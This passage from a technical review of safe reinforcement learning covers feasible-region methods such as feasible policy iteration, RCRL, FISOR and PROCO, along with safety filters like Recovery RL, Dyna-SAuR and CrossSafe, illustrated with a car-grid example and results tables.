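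Computing reachability on a grid requires a model and a system with few dimensions. Ganai and colleagues list a method that learns reachability values without a model for a 112-dimensional state, mostly laser scanner readings, but it doesn't guarantee an exact solution.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees if solved exactly | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No randomness, a bounded time to failure, a penalty above the threshold | Every optimal policy is safe and earns the highest safe return | Experience with rewards and failures, and a bound on the penalty |
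| Multiplier | Some policy meets the cost limit, and the duality gap is zero | Some optimal policy at the right multiplier meets the limit on average, but others may not | Experience with rewards and costs, and repeated updates of the multiplier |
| Safety critic (binary signal) | For a clear boundary, no randomness and a bounded time to failure | The value is zero exactly where failure is avoidable | Experience that includes failures, but no model |
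| Reachability | A margin function, and bounds on any disturbance | The feasible region, for every disturbance within the bounds | A model and a grid, or experience from which to learn an approximation |

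## How is a policy trained when the safe region is still being learned?

An agent that knew the feasible region from the start could maximise its reward among the actions that stay inside it. When the agent must learn the region and the policy together, each depends on the other. Experience with the current policy shows only the states from which that policy stays safe, and these may be a small part of the feasible region. For example, if the policy never changes speed, every state in which a car is moving appears unsafe, even if braking would prevent a crash. The agent can safely pursue reward only in the states it has identified as safe, but to enlarge that set it must also change what it does in other states.

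### Feasible for one step or for ever

Designers usually replace "avoid failure forever" with a condition that an algorithm can check over a few steps. The feasibility tutorial by Yang and colleagues distinguishes two properties of a state under such a condition. A state is *initially feasible* if some policy meets the condition now, and *endlessly feasible* if the controller can still meet it at every later step, whichever permitted actions it takes along the way.

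Suppose the condition is that the car must not hit the wall on the next step. A car parked three cells from the wall is endlessly feasible, because no sequence of permitted actions leads it into a trap. A car parked four cells away is only initially feasible, because it may accelerate to (3, 1) and then to (1, 2), which is irrecoverable. A looser condition makes more states initially feasible, but the tutorial proves that it can only shrink the set of endlessly feasible ones. The two sets coincide if the condition requires the next state to lie in the feasible region, but the agent does not yet know that region.

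Policies can have the same two properties. A model-predictive controller meets the condition whenever any policy can, but a half-trained policy may break it where a better policy would not. In an emergency-braking example from the tutorial, a policy trained for 50 steps met a one-step condition at first and broke it one step later. The vehicle violated the real constraint only after that. After 10,000 training steps, the whole trajectory met the condition.

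An engineer can use an unfinished policy safely only in that policy's own feasible region. Good training should expand that region until it equals the full feasible region.

### Growing the region round by round

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a procedure that does this. It extends policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Each round has three steps:

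1. **Evaluate the policy.** The algorithm computes the return $V^\pi(s)$ from every state.
2. **Identify its region.** The algorithm computes $F^\pi(s) = \gamma^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps before the policy first fails from $s$. If the policy never fails, $F^\pi(s)$ is 0, so the states with value 0 are the policy's feasible region.
3. **Improve the policy by region.** Inside the region, the new policy takes the action with the highest value of $r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')$ among those that lead to another state inside. Outside, it ignores reward and takes the action with the lowest $F^\pi(s')$.

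The region cannot shrink from one round to the next. From any state in the old region, the new policy moves only to states in that region. None of these is a failure, so the new policy avoids failure wherever the old one did. The region also gains every state from which a single action leads into it. $F^\pi$ is 0 after such an action and positive after any action that stays outside, so the new policy picks an action that leads into the region.

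The car shows how quickly this can work. It starts with the policy that never changes speed.

| Policy | Its feasible region | Return from (10, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | parked cars only | 8.190, ending in a crash |
| After round 1 | every feasible state except (4, 3) | 1.000 |
| After round 2 | every feasible state | 7.805 |
| After round 3 | every feasible state | 8.049 |

In the first round, a parked car has to stay parked, since accelerating would take it out of the region. Every moving car is outside the region, and for almost all of them braking delays the crash longest. The exception is (4, 3), where braking leads to (2, 2) and holding speed leads to (1, 3). The old policy crashes one step later from either state, so the two actions tie under the rule. The table shows the case where the tie is broken in favor of holding speed, which is the wrong action.

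In the second round, (2, 2) has joined the region, so the car brakes at (4, 3). Elsewhere it starts to pursue reward, but it is not yet allowed to pass through (4, 3), because the policy it is improving crashed from there. That restriction lowers its return from (10, 2) by 0.244 until the third round removes it. The algorithm never needs a penalty. Accelerating at (6, 2) looks rewarding in every round, but it leads to (3, 3), which never joins the region.

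Yang and colleagues prove that the largest error in $F^\pi$, compared with the best achievable values, is multiplied by at most $\gamma$ each round. The return also never falls in any state inside the old region. (In the table, the return at (10, 2) falls in the first round, but that state was outside the region then.) A multiplier method has no such guarantee for its intermediate policies. The proofs assume finitely many states, no randomness, and exact values of $V^\pi$ and $F^\pi$ in every round.

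### What remains with neural networks

FPI-SAC, the version for larger problems, adds the region step to soft actor-critic and replaces the exact values with neural networks. A network's output is never exactly 0, so a state counts as inside the region if its estimate of $F$ is below 0.1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a state passes this test even if the policy fails 230 steps later, because $0.99^{230}$ is about 0.099. Inside the region, the algorithm applies a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as the estimate approaches 0.1. This penalty keeps the policy away from the edge at first, and the algorithm gradually weakens it.

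Yang and colleagues compared FPI-SAC with CPO, two multiplier methods (SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag), and soft actor-critic with a handcrafted barrier function. The four control tasks were following another car, keeping to a lane, swinging up a pendulum and flying a quadrotor along a circle. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs with a violation, then the return on a scale where 0 matches a long-horizon model-predictive controller and −1 matches random actions.

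| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.17; 0.17 | 100; −17.56 | 0; −0.04 | 0; −0.06 |
| SAC-Lag | 0; −0.20 | 0; −0.22 | 0; −0.59 | 8.89; −5.81 |
| PPO-Lag | 2.78; −1.54 | 8.70; −0.36 | 2.90; −0.62 | 100; −94.34 |
| Handcrafted barrier | 4.17; −0.07 | 0; −3.84 | 8.70; −1.34 | 31.11; −28.43 |
| FPI-SAC | 0; −0.01 | 0; −0.25 | 0; −0.10 | 0; −0.03 |

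Only FPI-SAC avoided violations on all four tasks. SAC-Lag, the closest comparison because it builds on the same algorithm, had no violations on three tasks. Its return was lower than FPI-SAC's on two of those and about equal on the third, lane keeping. CPO did as well as FPI-SAC on the pendulum and the quadrotor.

Some of the larger gaps probably reflect poorly trained baselines. A working multiplier method should not produce a return of −94, which on this scale is far worse than acting at random. Yang and colleagues list neither the cost limit nor the multiplier settings for the baselines, so a reader cannot tell how much the baselines were tuned. The test was also small. The percentages fit about 15 to 24 starting states per task, so 4.17% would be one start in 24, and a policy that fails from 2% of feasible states could easily score zero.

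The comparison favoured the rivals in one respect, because the barrier functions used distances and speeds, whereas FPI-SAC learned only from a binary failure signal. The barrier functions' poor results are stronger evidence against the particular formulas tested than against barrier functions in general.

The cleanest evidence comes from four grid worlds, where tables replaced the neural networks. Feasible policy iteration and the multiplier method each kept one table for reward and one for cost, and differed only in how they used the cost table. Feasible policy iteration removed an action as soon as its cost showed it to be infeasible. The multiplier method avoided such an action only once the multiplier had grown large enough to outweigh the reward, and it learned more slowly and oscillated. On four Safety Gym navigation tasks, FPI-SAC had close to zero violations, but not zero. SAC-Lag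 was clearly unsafe on the two tasks with the "Point" robot, and CPO was unsafe on three of the four tasks.

### Leaving out states that never reach the goal

A parked car is safe but will never arrive anywhere. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, argue that exploring such states wastes experience if the task is to reach a goal. They replace $F^\pi$ with a function that also counts the steps to the goal:

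$$F^\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma^{N_g} & \text{if the policy reaches the goal after } N_g \text{ steps, before any failure,}\\ -\gamma^{N_c} & \text{if it fails first, after } N_c \text{ steps,}\\ 0 & \text{if it does neither.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the goal is again to be at rest within two cells of the wall. For a car that always brakes, the value is 0.729 at (4, 3), three steps from the goal, and −0.81 at (3, 3), two steps from a crash. At (10, 0) it is 0, because the car stays parked eight cells short of the goal. The algorithm proceeds as before, except that the region contains only the states with a positive value. Outside this region, the new policy chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest value.

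Qin and colleagues state that this region never shrinks either, but their theorem needs a further condition. A car that stays inside a safe region remains safe, but it can stay inside a region from which the goal is reachable without ever reaching the goal. Suppose the car gets a reward of −1 for each step in which it moves, and the old policy drives from (10, 0) to the goal in eight moving steps, for a return of −5.70. Waiting one step first gives 0.9 × −5.70 = −5.13, which is better, and the rule allows it because (10, 0) is in the region. The new policy therefore waits at every step and never arrives. This problem does not occur if the only reward is a positive one for reaching the goal, because waiting is then never better.

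In the car-following task, a region first appeared after 5,000 iterations, compared with 75,000 for feasible policy iteration. For the quadrotor, it took 5,000 iterations, compared with 150,000. Knowing the goal gives the learner a useful signal before it has learned where failures occur. However, someone has to specify the goal, and Qin and colleagues had to design one by hand for car following, which has no natural end point.

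They report near-zero violations on the same four Safety Gym tasks, while SAC-Lag failed to reach zero or fluctuated severely. They tested a fixed penalty only on Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes. Those results are maps of where each agent went and what values it learned, which provide little evidence about how a well-chosen penalty would perform on the robot tasks. The work comes from the same laboratory as feasible policy iteration, so it is not an independent check of the earlier results.

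### Keeping the multiplier but constraining the margin

Yu and colleagues kept the multiplier in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), known as RCRL, but changed what it enforces. Instead of limiting the expected cost, they require the smallest margin along the current policy's run to be non-negative. With $V_g^\pi(s)$ for that smallest margin, the problem that *Safe Score Matching* attributes to them is

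$$\max_\pi\ \begin{cases} V_r^\pi(s) \ \text{ subject to } V_g^\pi(s) \ge 0 & \text{from feasible starting states,}\\ V_g^\pi(s) & \text{from irrecoverable ones.}\end{cases}$$

Feasible policy iteration holds the region fixed while it improves the policy. In RCRL, the constraint depends on the policy that the algorithm is changing. RCRL gives each state its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, as the method of Ma and colleagues does. In RCRL, this multiplier rises while $V_g^\pi(s)$ is negative and falls while $V_g^\pi(s)$ is positive.

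The safety value, the policy and the multiplier now all change together. The safety value describes a particular policy, so it must keep up as the policy changes, and the multiplier should respond to a policy that has had time to adapt. RCRL therefore uses three learning rates, with the safety value learning fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. The safety value can then be treated as almost exact when the policy is updated, and the policy as almost optimal for the current multiplier when the multiplier is updated.

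With a constraint on the margin, the multiplier can fall, which it can never do with a cost limit of zero. When the car brakes in time from (4, 3), its smallest margin is 0.5, so the multiplier falls. Suppose each update subtracts a tenth of the smallest margin from the multiplier, and the car then switches to the policy that maximises return plus $\lambda$ times that margin. Braking in time is best only if $\lambda$ is above 0.95. Just below that, the best run holds speed and then brakes, ending one cell past the wall's position with a margin of −1.5. The multiplier then rises by 0.15 and falls by 0.05 in each of the next three updates, back to where it started, so one policy in four crashes.

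Changing the multiplier more slowly would only spread this cycle over more updates. If the car could adjust its speed continuously, the policy might settle where the smallest margin is exactly zero, but with whole-number speeds no run has that margin. In their paper on feasible policy iteration, Yang and colleagues also object that multiplier methods, including those with reachability constraints, are slow because they in effect solve a whole reinforcement learning problem for every value of the multiplier. Qin and colleagues nevertheless credit Yu and colleagues' algorithm with zero violations.

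RESPO, which Ganai, Gong and colleagues published in 2023, is designed for random outcomes, where a state is rarely just feasible or lost. It learns an estimate $\phi(s)$ of the probability of entering the failure set, and uses it to blend the two objectives:

$$\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\big(V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big) \;-\; \phi(s)\,V_c^\pi(s),$$

where $V_c^\pi$ is the expected discounted cost of violations. On the icy road, where $\phi$ is 0.037 at (7, 3), the first part has 96.3% of the weight there and the car mostly pursues reward at an acceptable cost. At (4, 3) its weight is 72.9%. At (3, 3), where $\phi$ is 1, reward drops out and the car only tries to reduce the cost. The multiplier drops out there too, so starts from which a crash is certain no longer push it up, as they do when one multiplier has to enforce an average limit. All this depends on $\phi$ being right, and the agent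 has to learn it while the policy is still changing.

### Removing the multiplier with the epigraph form

So and Fan (2023) avoid the multiplier by turning the constrained problem into a question about a target return. For any number $z$, one can ask whether some policy is safe and also earns at least $z$. This is the case exactly when

$$\max_\pi\ \min\Big\{\, \min_{t\ge 0} g(s_t),\;\; G^\pi - z \Big\} \;\ge\; 0,$$

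where $G^\pi$ is the policy's return. The first entry is negative if the run fails, and the second is negative if it earns too little. The best safe return is the largest $z$ that passes the test. Mathematicians call this the *epigraph form*, after the name for the set of points on or above a function's graph.

At (4, 3), the best safe run has a margin of 0.5 and a return of 2.9. For $z = 2.5$, its two entries are 0.5 and 0.4, so the test succeeds. For $z = 4$, its second entry is −1.1. A car that brakes once and then holds its speed hits the wall gently, with a margin of −0.5 and a return of 3.8. Its score of −0.5 is better but still negative, so the test correctly fails. Trying values of $z$ between 2.5 and 4 closes in on 2.9. From (3, 3), the test fails for every $z$ because the smallest margin is negative whatever the return.

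This formulation has no weighted sum, so it doesn't need a weight that grows or oscillates. For each $z$, the learner maximises one ordinary quantity. But the network must take $z$ as an extra input and learn a policy for many values of it, including values the agent will never use. A search must then find the right $z$ for each starting state. Errors in the learned values can make the search accept a return that no safe policy can achieve, and the policy for that $z$ may then trade safety for reward, as in the gentle collision.

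### Learning from recorded data

All these methods let the agent act while it learns, and their policies fail during training. An agent that learns only from recorded data avoids these failures, but it cannot test what would happen in situations the data doesn't cover.

FISOR, introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2024, applies the discounted safety recursion to recorded transitions. The recursion requires the value of the best action in each state, but a network's estimate for an action that was never tried there may be badly wrong. FISOR therefore fits an average of the values of recorded actions, weighted heavily towards the best ones. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high return in states it classifies as feasible, and to those that reduce the violation in other states.

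This only works if the records contain failures. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that careful operators rarely produce any. If a robot approaches an obstacle too fast, someone stops it before the collision. The last recorded state then looks safe, although the robot would have crashed without the intervention. In the car example, such a record would end at (3, 3).

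PROCO compensates for the missing failures in two ways. First, a large language model uses a plain-language description of the task and its safety rule to write a function that labels states as unsafe. The function has to flag every one of up to 100 recorded violations, and it may flag only a limited share of the safe data. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again. Second, PROCO learns a model of the dynamics from the records and simulates short continuations of them, with some noise in the actions. It keeps the simulated runs that end in a violation and uses them to train the safety value, assuming the worst prediction among several learned models.

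Xue and colleagues ask the language model for a stricter rule than the real one, so that the simulation does not have to look as far ahead. Suppose the rule counts a car one cell from the wall as unsafe. A car at (3, 3) that brakes then violates it after one simulated step instead of two, so errors in the simulation have less time to build up. The stricter rule also excludes (4, 3), because a car that brakes from there stops one cell from the wall. The agent therefore gives up some reward it could have earned safely.

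PROCO was tested on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with every violation removed from the training data. It was added to FISOR, LSPC and CAPS, which all learn from recorded data. The other three methods in the comparison were plain imitation; CDT, which imitates the records with a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models); and CCAC, which enforces a cost limit with cautious estimates.

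| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 of 17 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |

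Without failures in its training data, FISOR was less safe than plain imitation. It treated every state as feasible and optimised for reward, which led it away from the recorded behaviour and into violations. PROCO greatly reduced the constraint cost for all three methods, but it also lowered their average reward. FISOR's fell from 0.50 to 0.14, well below the reward from imitation.

The table counts a policy as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1. Costs are divided by 10, so a "safe" policy may still spend about ten steps per run in violation. The paper also claims safety gains above 400%, but these are not percentage reductions in cost. FISOR's gain of 1,011% is a drop of about 10.1 in its scaled cost, or a 94% reduction.

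In the comparison, the methods that normally allow a cost budget had a limit of zero, and no method received a continuous margin. But only PROCO had the written safety rule and the 100 violations, so the results show the value of that extra information as much as of the algorithm. Safety fell sharply when Xue and colleagues removed the learned model, the stricter rule or the check against data. When they restored all the recorded violations, PROCO was still safer than FISOR but earned less reward, so an engineer with plenty of recorded failures has less reason to use it.

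### When several separate actions are safe

A policy can fail even when the safe region is correct, because of the form of its output. Many algorithms represent a policy as a bell curve over actions. A drone flying straight at a pillar can pass it on the left or the right, but a single bell curve fitted to both options peaks in the middle, where the pillar is.

*Diffusion policies* can represent such a choice. They start from a random action and remove the noise in small steps, with a neural network supplying the direction of each step, so that different random starts can end on different sides of the pillar. FISOR already used one, trained to imitate records. Safe Score Matching trains one while the agent acts. With $Q_r$ for the return and $Q_g$ for the safety value after an action, the distribution that it aims for is

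$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} e^{\alpha Q_r(s,a)} \ \text{ if } Q_g(s,a)\ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise} & \text{in feasible states,}\\ e^{\beta\, Q_g(s,a)} & \text{in irrecoverable states.}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the policy favours the best actions. In a feasible state, the network learns to move a safe action in the direction that increases its return. In an irrecoverable state, it learns to move the action towards a smaller violation. This applies the division by region from feasible policy iteration to a whole distribution of actions. In a planar drone task with obstacles, the trained policy reached the goal by either of two routes from almost the same starting point.

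*Safe Score Matching* reports the best or nearly the best task performance on two quadrotor tasks and a simulated F-16 fighter jet, with few states wrongly labelled as safe. The multiplier baseline behaved unsafely more often, and the other reachability methods tended to be more cautious. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks that limit a robot's speed, the new method had the lowest cost of the methods compared and competitive reward.

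The methods in this kind of comparison do not all learn from the same signal. The paper defines cost as the size of a violation, which is 0 in every state outside the failure set, so only the reachability methods learn from near misses. This may explain part of their advantage. A fairer test would give the multiplier method a cost that starts to rise before failure, or give both methods only the binary signal, as in the experiments with feasible policy iteration.

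## Can unsafe actions be blocked while the agent runs?

A policy trained for safety can still choose an unsafe action while running. A *safety filter* checks each action before the machine carries it out, allowing the action if it would keep the system in the safe region and replacing it otherwise. The filter can be used with any policy, including one that was never trained for safety.

### How a filter decides

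A filter based on reachability needs the safety value $V$ and a *backup policy*, which always takes the action with the highest safety value. If the task policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$, and $a$ would lead to state $s'$, the machine carries out

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } V(s') \ge \varepsilon,\\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the threshold $\varepsilon$, which is zero or more.

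Suppose the car is at (6, 3) and its policy's next action is to hold speed. That would lead to (3, 3), which has a safety value of −0.5, so the filter rejects the action. The backup policy brakes instead and takes the car to (4, 2), where the safety value is 2.5.

With a threshold of 0, the filter permits every action that keeps the car in the feasible region. A designer who doubts the safety values can raise the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the car has to stay one cell further from the wall, and the best return from (6, 3) falls from 4.61 to 3.71.

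*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a common variant that checks only the current state and switches to the backup policy when $V(s)$ is no longer positive. This is too late for the car. The value at (6, 3) is 2.5, so the variant would let the car hold its speed and enter a state from which it can't avoid failure. To stop the car from accelerating at (6, 2), the threshold would have to be above 4.5, the value of that state. The car would then have to brake at (6, 2) even if its policy selected holding its speed, which is safe there. The variant works better on a robot that decides many times a second, because the value changes little between decisions.

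A filter can also test an action by simulation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy for up to 100 steps, and allows the action only if the simulated robot comes safely to a stop. If the backup policy brakes badly, the simulated run fails and the filter rejects the action. Mistakes in the backup policy therefore make the filter stricter but not unsafe, as long as the simulation is accurate.

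### Braking late or braking early

The switching filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged until the last safe moment, then replaces them completely. A filter based on a control barrier function intervenes earlier because it limits how far the safety value may fall in one step. It usually picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

The next table compares the two for a car that starts at (7, 3) and whose proposed action is always to accelerate. The barrier filter uses $\alpha = 0.5$, so the safety value may fall by at most half in each step.

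| Step | Switching filter: new speed | Distance left | Barrier filter: new speed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Return** | **5.61** | | **4.44** | |

Under the switching filter, the car keeps its top speed for one more step and then has to brake three times in a row. Under the barrier filter, it slows down sooner, creeps forward and stops a cell earlier, which reduces the return by about a fifth. The barrier filter can also make smaller corrections to the policy, which matters for a machine carrying passengers or a fragile load. At (4, 1), it makes the car hold its speed instead of accelerating, whereas the switching filter's backup policy would brake.

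### Recovery RL

An engineer rarely has an exact safety value for a robot that works from camera images. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns the whole filter from data. When its safety critic estimates that an action's risk is above a threshold, a *recovery policy* trained to minimise that risk takes over from the task policy. The critic and recovery policy first learn from recorded failures, most of which the researchers produced by deliberately steering the agent towards obstacles. Both then keep learning while the agent practises its task.

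The critic's discount factor and the threshold together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. Suppose the car holds its speed at (6, 3) and then crashes three steps later despite braking. With a discount factor of 0.9, an exact critic gives that action a risk of 0.729. With a factor of 0.5, the risk is only 0.125, so a threshold of 0.3 allows the action. The recovery policy then takes over at (3, 3), where holding speed has a risk of 0.5, but by that point no action can prevent the crash. *Recovery RL* reports that if the discount factor is very high, the learned critic spreads risk over so much of the state space that it hardly separates safe states from unsafe ones.

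Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, including mazes and lifting a block from among others without toppling them. They also tested it on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to move around printed obstacles guided by an overhead camera. To score each method, they added 1 to its number of successes and 1 to its number of violations, then divided the first by the second. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot.

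Most of the rival methods used the same type of critic and the same recorded failures, so the advantage probably came from using the critic to override actions instead of adding its estimate to the training objective. But the score is a ratio that nearly doubles when violations are halved, so a score 20 times higher does not mean 20 times as many completed tasks. The robot experiment had only three runs per method.

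In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a system that predicts a failure could call a person for help. But the call helps only if someone can still prevent the failure, which was impossible at (3, 3).

### Learning a filter inside a model

Eisele and colleagues train the filter in a learned model, where failures do no damage. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the prediction is unreliable. The filter must keep the system away from both the failure set and states and actions where the networks disagree.

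In each training round, the algorithm fits the model to the data collected so far, trains a new filter inside the model, and then trains the task policy under that filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. The new data go into the next round's model. As the networks' outputs agree over a larger region, the filter can permit more actions.

Dyna-SAuR's filter is itself a policy. In each state it draws a flat boundary through the space of possible actions and permits only those on one side. If the proposed action is on the other side, the system carries out the nearest permitted one. For a cart that a motor pushes left or right, the boundary cuts off part of the range of forces. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step the system stays inside the safe and well-predicted region. If the system leaves it, the filter receives a penalty of 100 and the run ends. A separate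 penalty for restrictiveness discourages the filter from forbidding nearly everything.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In a version of CartPole, the cart had to reach a goal close to the end of its track without letting the pole tilt too far. In Walker, a two-legged robot had to keep its height and lean within limits. If the robot jumps too hard, it will exceed the height limit whatever it does in the air, so the filter has to prevent the jump.

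Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with a multiplier method, an earlier learned filter and a model-based method without any safety mechanism, running each method ten times. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run on CartPole, and on both CartPole and Walker it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other three methods. It earned the highest return of the safe methods on CartPole and matched the multiplier method's return on Walker. The method without a safety mechanism earned more on both tasks.

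These failure counts exclude the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. CartPole needed 30,000 initial steps and Walker needed 4 million, a hundred times the 40,000 real steps in each later round. The comparison is fair in that the other methods had the same number of uncounted steps, but an engineer without existing records of a walking robot would first have to let it move unprotected for 4 million steps. The return on Walker also hardly rose from round to round, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of expanding the well-predicted region when a state has many dimensions.

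On CartPole, removing the method's penalty for restrictiveness lowered the return, though the filter still prevented failures. Removing the extra training from states shortly before a failure and from high-return runs made failures more frequent.

### Which action gets the credit

A filter changes what the agent can learn from its experience. Suppose the agent at (6, 3) proposes to accelerate and the filter brakes instead. The agent earns a reward of 2 and arrives at (4, 2). The learning algorithm can record this outcome as the result of either accelerating or braking.

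If the agent credits the executed action, braking, it never finds out what happens when it proposes to accelerate. If its estimate for accelerating starts too high, the estimate stays too high, and the agent may keep proposing to accelerate forever. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore credit the proposed action. When they credited the executed action instead, their agent rarely completed the block-lifting task. Dyna-SAuR stores the proposed action to train the task policy and the executed action to train the model, because the executed action determined what physically happened.

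Crediting the proposal can leave the agent dependent on the filter. At (6, 3) the filter turns every proposal into braking, so all three actions have the same value, 4.61. The agent therefore doesn't learn to prefer braking there, and it may drive into the wall if an engineer later removes the filter.

Dyna-SAuR reduces this dependence by subtracting the distance between the proposed and the executed action from the reward. If braking, holding and accelerating count as −1, 0 and 1, then proposing to accelerate at (6, 3) incurs a penalty of 2, which lowers its value to 2.61, so the agent learns to propose braking. The penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because an agent can avoid it by proposing only permitted actions. But it does not make the agent safe without the filter, since a learned policy may still make mistakes that the filter would have caught.

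### When training under a filter loses no return

A policy that trained without a filter can perform poorly when an engineer adds one. Take the car whose policy always proposes accelerating, starting from (6, 3). The filter makes it brake to a standstill three cells from the wall. It then sets off and stops twice more, ending one cell from the wall. Its speeds are 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, for a return of 4.22 instead of 4.61. Oh and colleagues call this "chattering", and it happens because the policy keeps proposing actions that trigger the backup policy. If, at (4, 2), the policy proposed holding the car's speed, the filter would allow it and the return would be 4.61.

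A policy that trains under the filter can discover this. Oh and colleagues prove that it then loses no return in the long run if the filter is *perfect*, which requires two things:

- The filter never carries out an action that could take the system out of the feasible region.
- It never changes an action that is certain to keep the system inside.

Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes $a$. The proof rests on the equation

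$$\max_{a}\Big(r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big) \;=\; \max_{a \text{ safe}}\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big),$$

where $V$ is now the ordinary value function for the task reward, and $s'$ follows the executed action on each side. The left side covers everything the agent can achieve by proposing any action at all. The filter turns each proposal into a safe action, so the left side cannot be larger. The agent can also obtain any safe action by proposing it, so the left side cannot be smaller. The filtered problem and the problem restricted to safe actions therefore have the same Bellman equation, and that equation has only one solution.

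The learning algorithm needs no changes. A fixed filter acts as part of the agent's environment, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges under the filter, as long as it still explores enough.

The theorem requires every run to start in the feasible region and the same filter to stay in place after training. If a filter is safe but too strict, the same argument shows that the agent can still reach the best return among the policies the filter permits, which is 3.71 for the car with a threshold of 1. A filter that keeps changing is harder to analyse. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that updates to their critic and recovery policy change the environment the task policy learns in. Dyna-SAuR avoids this within a round by keeping the filter fixed while it trains the task policy.

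Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The robot had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle between walls in the other. One filter checked the learned safety value, and the other simulated each action in advance. The robot committed no violations with the simulating filter in five training runs on each task. It committed some with the value-based filter, but fewer than CPO or an agent whose only deterrent was that a violation ended the episode.

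Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and got higher returns than the others. The theorem does not imply higher returns, because an unfiltered agent could have found the same policy. The filter probably helped by keeping the agent from spending training time on runs that hit the wall.

The violation counts begin only after the backup policy has trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for the tasks. The simulating filter also needs an accurate copy of the robot and its surroundings at every decision, which is available in a simulator but much harder to obtain for a real robot.

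### Failures that a camera can see

A person can recognise some failures in a photograph, but no simple formula measures how close the robot is to causing them. For example, if a robot arm pulls up an open bag of sweets by its bottom corner, the sweets spill out. The spill can also become unavoidable before it is visible.

Nakamura and colleagues built a filter for such cases on a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. They trained a classifier on labelled images to supply the margin function, then applied the discounted safety recursion of Fisac and colleagues to simulated runs inside the world model. The robot learns the backup policy from these runs, so it does not need recordings of successful recoveries.

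The world model's training data must still include the consequences of bad actions. Nakamura and colleagues trained theirs on a mixture of successes, random movements and failures. In a simple driving task, they started each imagined run from a real image and stopped it after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data.

The learned safety monitor reached an $F_1$ score of 0.984, where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. The filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. On a real Franka arm, the filter let a person steer the robot freely and corrected the movements that would have spilled the sweets. It also worked with bag colours and backgrounds absent from the training data.

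Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would be safe only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. If the world model's training data includes no examples of a bag tearing, the filter cannot predict a spill from a torn bag.

### One filter for several robots

*CrossSafe* tests whether several robots can share one safety filter, because building a separate filter for each robot requires new data each time. The same gripper movement can be safe for one arm but make another arm's elbow hit something, so the filter's network receives each robot's joint structure, the speed of its links and their positions relative to nearby objects. The network estimates a safety value for a proposed movement and supplies a backup movement when that value is negative.

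The simulated experiments used five two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. The researchers put a drinks carton in the robot's path and used a motion planner that ignored it, so the unfiltered robots collided often. They trained five filters, each on four of the robots, and tested every filter on all five robots. The table gives the percentage of runs with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filters trained on this robot | Filter not trained on it |
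|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| **Average** | **64.1** | **39.8** | **49.8** |

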